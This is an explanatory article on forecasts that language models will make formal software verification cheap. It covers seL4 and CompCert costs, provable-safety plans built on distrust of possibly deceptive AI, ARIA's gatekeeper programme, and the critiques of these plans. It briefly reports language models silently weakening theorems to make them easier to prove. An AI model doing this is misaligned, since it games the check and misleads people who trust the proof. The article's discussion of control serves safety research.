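# Forecasts that AI will make large-scale formal verification cheap

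## Formal verification and what it cost before language models

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, with a machine checking the proof. The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must do or must never do. A proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas testing can reveal errors only on the inputs tried. The basic ideas date from the 1960s, but few programs have such a proof, because specialists had to write it by hand, which could take years even for a small program. Between 2023 and 2026, advocates of provable AI safety (who want machine-checked proofs about what AI systems do) and researchers in software verification predicted that language models would soon take over most of this work.

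### A small program and its proof

A program can divide a whole number *a* by a whole number *b* using only subtraction. It starts with a quotient *q* = 0 and a remainder *r* = *a*. As long as *r* is at least *b*, it subtracts *b* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. It then returns *q* and *r*. For 17 divided by 5, *r* goes from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2, and *q* ends at 3.

The specification consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition, *a* ≥ 0 and *b* > 0, is assumed to hold when the program starts. The postcondition, *a* = *q*·*b* + *r* with 0 ≤ *r* < *b*, must hold when it finishes.

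Nobody can try all pairs of numbers, so the proof needs a way to cover all runs at once. It uses an invariant, a property that holds at every step of a program's run and that the proof relies on. (For a loop, "every step" means each time the program is about to decide whether to go round again.) Here the invariant is *a* = *q*·*b* + *r* and *r* ≥ 0, and the argument has four steps:

1. At the start *q* = 0 and *r* = *a*, and 0·*b* + *a* = *a*, so the invariant holds.
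2. One pass of the loop turns *q*·*b* + *r* into (*q* + 1)·*b* + (*r* − *b*), which is the same number. The pass happens only if *r* ≥ *b*, so the new remainder is not negative.
3. When the loop stops, *r* < *b*. Together with the invariant, that is the postcondition.
4. The loop does stop, because *b* > 0 makes *r* shrink on every pass and *r* cannot fall below 0.

Someone who forgot to require *b* > 0 would get stuck at step 4 and discover that the program runs forever when *b* is 0. An omission from the postcondition is more dangerous. Without the clause *r* < *b*, a program that always returns *q* = 0 and *r* = *a* provably meets the specification.

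Proofs about real systems have the same structure. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel, which is a very small operating-system core with unlimited access to the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe the proof as a mass of statements with preconditions and postconditions, about 80% of which concern the preservation of invariants. This is difficult because an invariant can involve the whole kernel. The invariant above concerns a single loop, but one about the kernel's list of waiting threads must remain true through every function in the kernel, since any of them might overwrite the list by accident. The team proved more than 150 invariants, most of them interrelated.

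### Proof assistants, automated verifiers and the trusted base

This work mostly uses two kinds of tool. One is the proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean, in which a person or an AI writes a proof that the tool checks. The tool displays what remains to be proved and which assumptions are available. The user enters a command, called a tactic, that simplifies the goal, splits it into smaller ones or proves it. The saved sequence of tactics is the proof script. Large proofs use lemmas, which are intermediate statements proved on the way to the main theorem. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on seL4's proofs, puts the number of lemmas and theorems in that project at more than 100,000.

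To use an automated program verifier, such as Dafny, Verus or SPARK, the programmer annotates the code with its precondition and postcondition. The tool derives proof obligations from these annotations and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for proofs without guidance. If the solver fails, the programmer adds hints. For the division program, the main hint would be the invariant, and the solver could then attempt the arithmetic of the four steps. *Formally verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2016) places such tools midway on a scale that runs from automatic analysers of basic safety to proof assistants, which can establish full correctness but need the most human interaction.

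The tools also differ in what their users must trust. A proof assistant passes every step through its proof checker, or kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects each proof. If the checker is sound, an accepted proof establishes the stated theorem, whether a professor or an unreliable language model wrote it. Users of an automated verifier usually also have to trust the solver and the software that generated the proof obligations. The seL4 team used solvers to show that seL4's compiled binary matches its C code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) concede in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the result is, strictly speaking, no longer an end-to-end theorem in Isabelle.

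The checker's guarantee covers only the theorem as stated. The essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an enthusiastic account of AI-written compiler proofs, warns that language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove.

A proof's trusted base is everything that it assumes is correct: the specification, the model of the language or hardware, the proof checker and any unverified code. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy (2009) listed the trusted base of CompCert, a C compiler that he and his collaborators verified in Rocq. It contains the formal definitions of C and of the processor's assembly language; the unverified parser, assembler and linker; the tools that turned the Rocq text into a running program; and Rocq itself. Leroy worried least about Rocq. He thought the definitions were the most delicate item, because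 expert review and testing can give reasonable but not formal confidence that they match real C.

In 2009, seL4's trusted base included the compiler, the assembly code, cache handling and the hardware. The start-up code was also unproven, which is why *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, counts only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. Later work on the binary removed the compiler and linker from the trusted base and took roughly two person-years.

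### Five parts of the cost

The price of a verified system has five parts, which matter separately because AI need not lower them together.

- Specification: writing down what the program must do, and making sure that this is what people want from it.
- Model: defining the programming language or the hardware formally, so that theorems about the program's behaviour are possible at all. For the division program the model settles, for instance, whether *q* and *r* are unbounded integers or 32-bit machine words.
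- Proof: finding the lemmas and invariants, and writing the proof scripts or the hints for a solver.
- Checking time: the computing time that the proof checker or solver needs, and the waiting that it imposes on whoever is writing the proof.
- Upkeep: repairing proofs when the code, the specification or the tools change.

A language model that only writes proof scripts reduces the work of proving, but not the work of writing the specification and the formal model. These tasks also overlap in practice. The seL4 team wrote its main specification in about four person-months, but the proof work then led to about 300 changes to it. About half of the changes to this specification and a more detailed one below it came from errors in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof more convenient.

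Historical accounts tend to leave out the computer time spent checking proofs. The seL4 team built a suite that rechecks its proofs after every change to the code, yet its effort figures count only people's time. This omission was reasonable when people wrote every proof script, but it is less so for an AI that submits hundreds of failed attempts.

### The seL4 baseline

Nearly every forecast of cheap verification starts from the 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel, which had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein and colleagues reported that the proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Designing and programming the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years, about a ninth as much work as the proof.

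The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, converts these totals into 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code. The first number is 200,000 divided by 8,700. The second follows if a working year has about 220 days:

20 person-years × 220 days ÷ 8,700 lines ≈ 0.51 person-days per line.

Both numbers are correct as averages, but they charge the whole research programme to one kernel. In the original paper, about 9 of the 20 person-years went into formal language frameworks, proof tools, automation, extensions to Isabelle and libraries, much of which a later project could use again. Only 11 went into the proof specific to seL4. The 200,000 lines likewise include frameworks, libraries and proofs that a program generated; the two main proofs have about 165,000 between them, or 19 per line of C. Klein and colleagues expected that a similar kernel, verified with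 the same method, would need 6 person-years of proof. The same division then gives quite different prices:

| Effort counted | Person-years | Person-days per line of C |
|---|---|---|
| All verification work on seL4 | 20 | 0.51 |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 | 0.28 |
| Team's estimate for a similar new kernel | 6 | 0.15 |

The last row is a prediction by people with a stake in the method, so it deserves less weight than the other two rows. Anyone who compares an AI-written proof with half a person-day per line should say whether the AI also had to build its own tools. If it started from an existing model of C and existing libraries, 0.28 person-days per line is the fairer comparison.

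The 11 person-years went into two proofs of refinement, each showing that a higher-level description of the system permits everything a lower-level one can do. Showing that a detailed, executable design refines the abstract specification took 8 person-years, and showing that the C code refines the design took just under 3. About 80% of the 8 person-years, or some 6.4, went into establishing invariants, which meant working out what is always true of the kernel's data and showing that every operation keeps it true. This was more than half of all the proof work specific to the kernel, and it is harder to automate than the routine steps of a proof script.

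The specifications themselves took comparatively little effort. The abstract one took four person-months, and setting up the automatic translation of the executable one took three. The effort spent on the model of C is unknown because it is not separated from the rest of the 9 person-years for frameworks and tools.

Trustworthy Systems gives another total for seL4, about 25 person-years, which includes design, documentation and programming. Toby (2015), a researcher at NICTA, the Australian institute where the team worked, advised readers of the seL4 mailing list to rely instead on the 2014 paper, which gives 20.5 person-years for the correctness proof and 22.7 with the kernel's development. That paper puts the total at $362 per line of code. Industry's rule of thumb for a high level of conventional security certification, which gives weaker assurance, was $1,000 per line. (The 2009 paper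 printed that figure as $10,000, which the team later called a typo.) seL4 was therefore already cheap compared with the most demanding conventional engineering, but verified software still took more effort than ordinary software. The hoped-for 8 person-years for a new kernel and its proof were twice what a standard estimating tool gave for the same amount of code without any proof.

In 2014 Klein and colleagues used that ratio to predict that verified software of this size would be competitive in all circumstances if the cost of verification fell by another factor of two. They were optimistic that automation would achieve that reduction in the near future. Nearly twelve years later, Kleppmann still described formal verification as mostly limited to research projects.

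Effort per line is also a poor guide to the work needed for larger or more loosely coupled systems. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's designers, describes verification effort as growing roughly with the square of the size of the specification. Splitting a system into *k* equal modules could in theory divide the effort by *k*, but he calls this highly optimistic because the modules together would almost certainly need a longer specification than the undivided system. Splitting would help little with a microkernel anyway, because its functions depend so heavily on one another. Half a person-day per line may therefore be too high for a library of independent functions and far too low for a large system with many interdependent parts. CompCert, the other common point of reference, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, 76% of them proof, according to Leroy. By 2018 it had grown to some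 100,000 lines and 6 person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

These totals exclude later maintenance. Klein and colleagues could not give a general figure for it, but they recorded the effort that several changes took during the project. Small local optimisations were easy to re-verify. A new system call that bundled existing ones took a day to design and program and less than a week to prove. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months of programming and another 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof. The effort depends on which invariants a change disturbs, and the number of lines changed can be a poor guide to that. For example, a new kind of single-use permission for replying to messages touched less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants on which much of the kernel relied, and the repair took about one person-year,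 or 17% of the original proof effort.

The proofs have kept growing with the kernel, as each new platform, feature and security property added more to prove. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had reached 480,000 lines. In *The seL4 Verification Journey*, Andronick (2022) put the proofs at more than a million lines.

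## Forecasts by proponents of provable safety

Advocates of provable safety want machine-checked proofs on a scale far beyond seL4. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful computers should run only programs that carry a proof that they meet a safety specification. They would first protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. Their other examples include drones and DNA synthesis machines. The plan could not work if every kernel took a team of specialists several years to verify, so it depends on a forecast that AI will do the proving.

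### Why the safety case needs cheap proofs

The plan assumes that people cannot trust the AI that writes the software, because it may be deceptive or its work may be too long and complicated for anyone to follow. People therefore write the specification, with some help from AI, and the AI supplies a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A sound proof checker that the AI cannot alter then accepts or rejects the proof, so the AI's motives do not matter as long as the specification is right.

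This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the time needed to check one grows only in proportion to its length. *Provably safe systems* cites a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is only 300 lines of Python. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) concludes that people need to understand the few hundred lines of the checker, but not the system or its proof. People must still understand the specification and, for a physical system, the mathematical model of its surroundings.

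Provable safety requires a proof for every program that matters. At seL4's rate of 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years, assuming that effort grows only in proportion to length, which Heiser doubts. Tegmark and Omohundro would accept a high cost. They put the world economy at $105 trillion and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. But too few specialists can write the proofs, however much is spent, so they need AI to build verified systems "rapidly and at scale". They also want global standards that would require hardware makers to refuse unproven code. Dalrymple and colleagues are more concerned about cost, because an expensive safety measure gives developers a reason to cut corners.

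### Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast of 2023

In September 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that their path to safe AI would "soon be technically feasible". They expected mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a neural network) and AI for formal verification to make this possible. On software specifically, they wrote that, if current trends continued, people "may soon routinely use AI to prove program properties vastly faster and better". They gave no year or price. They conceded that no AI could yet verify code without human help at the level their plan required.

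The forecast covers almost everything, including ordinary software, hardware, AI systems and even social institutions. But it does not involve proofs about large neural networks, because the authors consider their inner workings too messy. They expect AI to discover useful algorithms and then re-express them as conventional code, either by writing the code directly or by extracting it from a trained network. This involves four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They consider the last two hard and want people to keep control of the specification.

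Their main evidence came from mathematics. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems automatically, and in 2022 Meta's HyperTree Proof Search reached 82.6%. These results are weaker evidence about software than they seem, because people had already stated and proved the theorems, whereas part of the work on seL4's invariants was finding out what was true. A success rate also gives easy and hard theorems equal weight, so a tool that proves 82.6% of the theorems may save far less than 82.6% of the labour.

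Tegmark and Omohundro also had a theoretical reason for optimism. They treated proving as a search that takes about 2^(2*n*) attempts for a proof of length 2*n*. If an intermediate statement splits the proof into two halves of length *n*, the search takes only 2^*n* + 2^*n* attempts. For *n* = 20, that is about 2 million instead of about a trillion. This saving requires already having the right intermediate statement. They expected language models to supply it, since good programmers usually have an informal argument for why their code works and tend to divide large programs into small functions. This is plausible for loosely connected code but less so for a tightly coupled kernel such as seL4.

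*Provably safe systems* also argues from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. The paper infers that, because a computer has finitely many states, a safety property without a proof can be violated, and a sufficiently capable AI may find a way to do so. However, cheap verification needs short proofs, and the theorem puts no limit on a proof's length. One way to prove something about a finite machine is to examine every state, but a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more states than the observable universe has atoms.

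Tegmark (2023) predicted in *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk published that December, that AI would revolutionise formal verification as it had other fields, but again gave no date. He described an experiment in which he and Ziming Liu trained a small neural network to add binary numbers. An automated procedure then extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and a proof in Dafny established that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark called this a toy example. It is about as large as the division program in the previous section, so it supports the claim that the approach is possible but is little evidence of what it would cost at scale. He still thought the result strengthened the case for banning artificial general intelligence that lacks provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds.

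### Guaranteed safe AI and ARIA's first plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, took up similar ideas through its programme director David Dalrymple. In *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need*, Dalrymple (2023) thought that formally verifying a fully general AI might be impossible, but that people could probably use such an AI to develop specifications and then certifiable solutions. He wrote only that models of the physical and social world good enough to support proofs of safety would "eventually" be possible, and he did not forecast the cost of verification.

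Guaranteed safe AI, a framework Dalrymple and colleagues published in May 2024, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a full proof or a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. Ordinary program verification is a special case, in which the world model may consist only of assumptions about the program's inputs and what an attacker can do.

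The paper says that strong guarantees impose a "very high burden" even for simple properties of software, because they take highly specialised labour. Its authors thought AI might automate much of this labour at a near-expert level before reaching ASL-4, a category in Anthropic's risk scale that they equate roughly with human-level intelligence and above. They outline how developers could train such an AI:

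1. A language model collects and indexes the existing literature in mathematics and computer science.
2. A translation model turns informal statements from that literature into formal ones.
3. A second model, the prover, tries to prove them, sometimes with the informal proof as a guide.
4. If a statement turns out to be provable and as useful as its informal counterpart, developers count the translation as correct and use it to train the translation model. Successful proofs likewise serve to train the prover.

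The paper gives a timeline only for this training loop, for which "a full solution may be realizable in the coming years". It bases this forecast on working prototypes of several parts of the loop. The forecast is for an expert-level reasoning system, and the paper still lists formal verification at scale among the difficult open problems.

They also predicted that good specifications and scalable methods, once they exist, could be reused to check each new AI system at a much lower marginal cost, whereas tests have to be repeated for every system. If the specifications and methods cost *F* and each further system costs *m* to verify, the average cost over *N* systems is *F*/*N* + *m*. Reuse reduces the first term. The second depends on how much of each proof is specific to the system, and the cost of changes to seL4 suggests that much of it can be.

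The paper's applications range from C-to-Rust translation to household robots and climate stabilisation. The proposal closest to the software forecasts is to replace bug-ridden legacy code with verified re-implementations. An AI would infer from the old code what it was meant to do, refine the specification with the people who depend on the software, and write a new version proven to meet that specification. This shifts much of the work from proving the code correct to establishing what it should do, because the old code contains the bugs that the new version is supposed to remove.

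ARIA meanwhile set up a similar programme. Its founding thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), first appeared in February 2024. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits when they balance an electricity grid, for example, or optimise clinical trials. The programme had three parts. The first would create languages and tools for models, specifications and proof certificates, the second would develop the machine learning, and the third would apply both to real problems. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning part, according to its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*. This suggests that ARIA did not expect general-purpose models to acquire the necessary abilities within a year or two, since it would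 then have had little reason to spend that money.

### How the plans changed in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications for its main phase closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the required capabilities to "come online soon by default". He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no team. His evidence was a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. He inferred from this evidence about programming in general that proving would improve as well.

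Dalrymple also gave the programme a new leading example, a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He pointed to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which had shown a decade earlier that formal methods could make software meaningfully secure. In ARIA's most direct statement about cost, he said AI might make it possible to do the same "faster and cheaper".

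In *Provably Safe AI*, another short talk from the same week, Tegmark (2025) reported measurements of AI's performance on programs. He used "vericoding" for a process in which a person writes a formal specification and AI writes both the program and its proof. His group's success rates at vericoding were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing code correct, the rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Tegmark expected the vericoding rates to get much better "soon", and added that his collaborators were still verifying the messaging app Signal. The success rates are far more relevant to software than the Metamath results he and Omohundro cited in 2023, but they come from a benchmark and are not prices. The large differences between languages also make it hard to speak of a single rate of progress.

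By May 2026 ARIA had a new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, written by programme director Ammann. She reports that the £18 million has gone to the tooling part of the programme, and gives both a technical and a political reason for the change of direction. The political reason is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. She writes that proof effort "has historically scaled poorly with system size" and that AI-enabled tooling "stands to change" this. Elsewhere the thesis presents cheaper verification as an ambition or a conditional, and it lists how fast AI-assisted formal methods will spread as an open question.

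The new budget suggests that ARIA expects proofs to become easier to produce without its help, but considers checking time, models and specifications worth public money. It funds checkers that many agents can use in parallel without waiting for one central kernel, and ways to help people write and audit specifications, on which trust increasingly depends as proofs grow. It no longer funds a dedicated team to train AI to prove things.

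Ammann supports the expectation with two kinds of evidence. During HACMS, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, in one case aboard a manned helicopter. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, independently rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The first is evidence for the value of verified software and the second for AI's programming ability, but neither measures the cost of an AI-written proof. ARIA has started to fund a more direct test. In September 2026 it invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to reach goals that would otherwise be intractable. The teams are to work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack what they build. In an earlier call for the same work, ARIA described the claim that AI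 makes such defence "practical at scale" as a hypothesis to be tested.

| Date | Source | Timing given | What it covers | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2023 | Tegmark and Omohundro | "soon" | Software, hardware, AI re-expressed as code, institutions | Proof rates in mathematics |
| Dec. 2023 | Tegmark | none | Software, AI re-expressed as code | Binary addition |
| May 2024 | Dalrymple and colleagues | "in the coming years", for the training loop | Software, AI and physical systems | Prototypes of parts of the loop |
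| Nov. 2025 | ARIA | "soon", for AI capabilities | Software first, then wider uses | General progress of AI models |
| Nov. 2025 | Tegmark | "soon", for better success rates | Software extracted from or written by AI | Benchmark success rates |
| May 2026 | Ammann | none | Software first, then physical systems | HACMS, AI programming results |

None of these sources gives a year by which verification will be cheap, or a price that would count as cheap, so the forecasts are hard to refute. The next section covers predictions by researchers who verify software for a living.

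### Objections about the physical world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both the 2023 proposal and the 2024 framework, argues that proofs that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make smallpox, or that a drone cannot hurt anyone, would be worth a great deal of money even without AI. He says engineers would already have produced several such proofs if they were remotely practical, but he knows of none.

How much the lack of examples proves depends on why they are missing. Most ordinary software also lacks a proof, in large part because proofs take so much labour, which AI might supply. seL4 and CompCert show that such proofs were already possible for those willing to put in the work. Dickson gives a different explanation for physical systems. Nobody has complete formal rules for biology, and nobody can measure the initial state of a human body well enough to calculate what a new virus would do to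 it. Reducing the labour of writing proofs would solve neither problem. He gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers verified the internal design of the onboard software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor would not crash the computer.

Ammann answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main reply is that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove some safety properties, provided the statement is true. Researchers in formal methods call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps for much that cannot. In her example, one could rule out infection by a virus without simulating a whole body, by testing each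 of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of a human cell and showing that none can help the virus enter. She admits that such a rule would also block some useful gene therapies and that the full scheme is beyond current technology.

This answers the demand for exact simulation, but somebody must still show that the model allows for everything that can really happen, and no theorem inside the model can show that. Ammann would also add a monitor that compares the running system with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup if they diverge. This is sensible engineering, but by proposing it Ammann concedes that the model may be wrong.

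Dickson also objects that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Ammann replies that weaker guarantees can still be useful, such as a proof that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding a limit. This is a fair defence of the 2024 framework, which explicitly allows such guarantees, but a less convincing one of Tegmark and Omohundro, who repeatedly describe harmful behaviour as "provably impossible".

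### Does the difficulty only move elsewhere?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing Python software, made a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He argues that a proof that relies on a world model only shifts the problem, because the people who wrote it must then convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

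In the framework paper, Dalrymple and colleagues infer that if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, that lower limit is about 37%. With ε = 0.000001 and the same *n*, it is 99.9%. The proof is equally valid in both cases. Making it a thousand times cheaper would not change either limit, whereas a more accurate world model would raise them.

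The framework's defenders reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets people inspect them. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it does not show that formal modelling is the best use of limited time, the claim Hatfield-Dodds disputes.

Hatfield-Dodds's other objections concern AI systems more than the physical world. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and computers store them as rounded numbers that do not follow the laws of ordinary arithmetic. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid this problem by extracting algorithms from neural networks and deploying those instead. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people would keep using neural networks and some risk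 would remain. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the extracted algorithms to perform as well as the networks, but the example Tegmark presented in 2023 was a simple one, binary addition.

The two sides come closest to disagreeing about AI itself when they discuss timing. Dickson expects AI to help with proving, but he thinks only superintelligence would help enough with modelling and specification, and by then it would be too late. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites AI's progress on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, where the best success rate rose from 26% to 63% in a year. That is evidence that AI will help with proving, which Dickson already accepts. For modelling, Ammann relies on an analogy with programming assistants, which suggest code and find errors while a person stays in charge.

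### What the objections mean for software

Neither critic disputes that AI will make proofs about ordinary software cheaper. Hatfield-Dodds says he is broadly in favour of using AI to develop verified software, but he denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. Ammann does not recommend the framework for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She argues that securing critical software would be a major achievement even if the method never extended to physical systems. The dispute about DNA machines and household robots therefore has little bearing on whether verified kernels will become cheaper.

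The objection about world models also applies to software, though less strongly. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That specification is easy to write, but a proof of it rules out only the forms of access that the model of the machine describes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Preventing such attacks requires a more detailed hardware model and a new proof based on it, and an AI that writes proofs with little effort reduces only the work of producing the proof.

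## Predictions by software verification practitioners

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. His argument starts from a comparison of costs. A developer has a financial reason to prove a program correct only if

cost of the proof < expected cost of the bugs that the proof would prevent.

Kleppmann thinks that for most software, formal verification costs more than the bugs it would prevent, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. He expects AI to lower the cost of verification enough to make it worthwhile for much more software. His prediction has five premises: AI will soon write proofs without help, the proof checker makes the AI's errors harmless, AI-written code creates demand for proofs, specifications are much easier to write than proofs, and culture will then be the main obstacle.

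### Proofs without human help

In his newsletter article *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, Kleppmann acknowledged that a specialist still had to guide the AI, but he found it easy to imagine proofs being fully automated "in the next few years".

An experiment from earlier that year shows how far AI had to go. Mike Dodds, who works at the formal methods company Galois, used Claude Code to formalise in Lean a paper on concurrent programs that he had co-written in 2009 (Dodds 2025, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a language model that reads and edits files, runs tools and retries based on the results. Dodds had it draw up a plan, state each theorem with a dummy proof and fill in the real proof later. He wrote almost no Lean himself, and about halfway through the plan he had 2,535 lines.

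The agent completed many hard steps alone, but it needed Dodds as a "project manager", and he thinks the work took longer than it would have by hand. He blames rare conceptual mistakes that produced no error message. The agent wrote its misunderstanding into comments, later treated the comments as fact and built on them, and only someone with experience of such proofs could sort out the result. An agent that makes few mistakes may therefore save little labour if a specialist has to find them.

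Reports from 2026 suggest that specialists are doing a smaller share of the work. Slides from the Lean project (June 2026) describe how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the part of the Move programming language that checks the safe use of references. With Claude, this took him 27 working days, four to five times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. He still had to supply new proof strategies, and reasoning about function calls took two days. Later that year, Google DeepMind's agents verified Signal's encryption library. People still defined the scope and reviewed the 1% of the codebase that the agents flagged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (2026).

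Dodds and Sergey each compare the time they took with a guess about how long the work would have taken by hand. Dodds himself cites a trial by METR in which programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

The most convincing confirmation of this premise would be for programmers with no training in proof to give an AI the code and specification of several new systems, each about as large and interdependent as seL4, and get back proofs that the checker accepts. The forecast was for "the next few years", which can hardly extend past 2030, so it was wrong if specialists still have to supply the difficult invariants then. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a large step in this direction. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source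 libraries. However, a security property is usually much narrower than the full correctness that the seL4 team proved, and the number of libraries is not a measure of how much help Claude needed with each.

### What the proof checker catches

Kleppmann considers proof writing one of the best uses for a language model, because the checker rejects nonsense and the agent has to try again. This is well founded as a narrow claim about invalid proofs. Only an accepted proof of a false theorem would refute it, and running a second, independent checker can guard against that. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, with a Lean proof of several hundred thousand lines. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in a Superinteressante interview, *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* (2026), that members of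 the Lean community ran the proof through checkers they had built themselves and it passed. Mathematicians continued to debate whether the theorem answers the original question.

The broader claim that errors are harmless is much weaker, because no checker can verify that a definition matches its author's intent. Dodds estimates that definitions made up more than 60% of his Lean code. He trusts the theorems, but he would need a long, arduous audit to trust the definitions as much. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that much of the enthusiasm for AI and verification rests on the false assumption that formal work is free of "slop".

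Specialists could settle whether the broader claim is true by auditing a random sample of AI-written proofs that a checker had accepted, looking for weakened theorems and for definitions that do not match their names. The claim would hold up only if they found almost none. Errors that the checker does catch also take time, since Dodds's agent fairly often got stuck and kept trying the same failing strategy.

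### Demand for proofs of AI-written code

Carefully reviewing AI-written code by hand uses up much of the time that AI saved. Kleppmann concludes that developers will want the AI to prove its code correct instead. This prediction would look more likely if companies stopped reviewing code once it had a proof and paid for the specifications that proofs require, and less likely if they stopped reviewing code without replacing the review.

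In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026), an essay that otherwise supports Kleppmann, De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who accepts all of an AI's changes without reading them. Karpathy is more cautious with code he cares about, which suggests that the demand for proofs may be limited to a small part of all software.

Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, reports a large rise in Google searches for formal verification over the previous two years and names AI coding as the main cause. He argues that once programs are very quick to write, all further gains must come from making sure they are correct. Searching is free, however, so the rise shows curiosity but not willingness to pay. AI that attacks software gives companies a stronger reason to pay for verification. Anthropic, which sells the kind of models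 that would write the proofs, warns that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs and that standard defences no longer suffice. If so, the cost of bugs in Kleppmann's inequality is rising while the cost of verification falls.

Developers who want more assurance may still choose better testing. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Antithesis, a company run by Will Wilson that sells software testing, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further defects in the verified code with its own tests.

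### Whether specifications are the easy part

Kleppmann calls writing a specification "vastly easier and quicker" than writing the proof by hand. The seL4 figures support him, since the abstract specification took only about 3% as much work as the kernel-specific proof. But the proof then required many changes to the specification, so some of the proof effort went into finding errors in the specification. An AI prover would have to report such errors instead of working around them.

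Hillel Wayne, who teaches and consults on formal methods, doubts that AI helps ordinary programmers write specifications. In 2025, in *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users*, he recommended AI to people who already use TLA+, a language for describing a system's design so that a tool can search it for faults. A year later, in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, he looked at what beginners were producing and responded directly to Kleppmann and de Moura. Wayne (2026) examines an AI-written specification from a project for sharing data about security threats. It defines the system as allowed to import a batch of data if the batch is signed or the policy permits unsigned batches. It then asserts that the system may not import an unsigned batch when the policy forbids them. This assertion follows from the definition alone, so it would hold however badly the program behaved. The file also did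 not compile, so nobody had run it.

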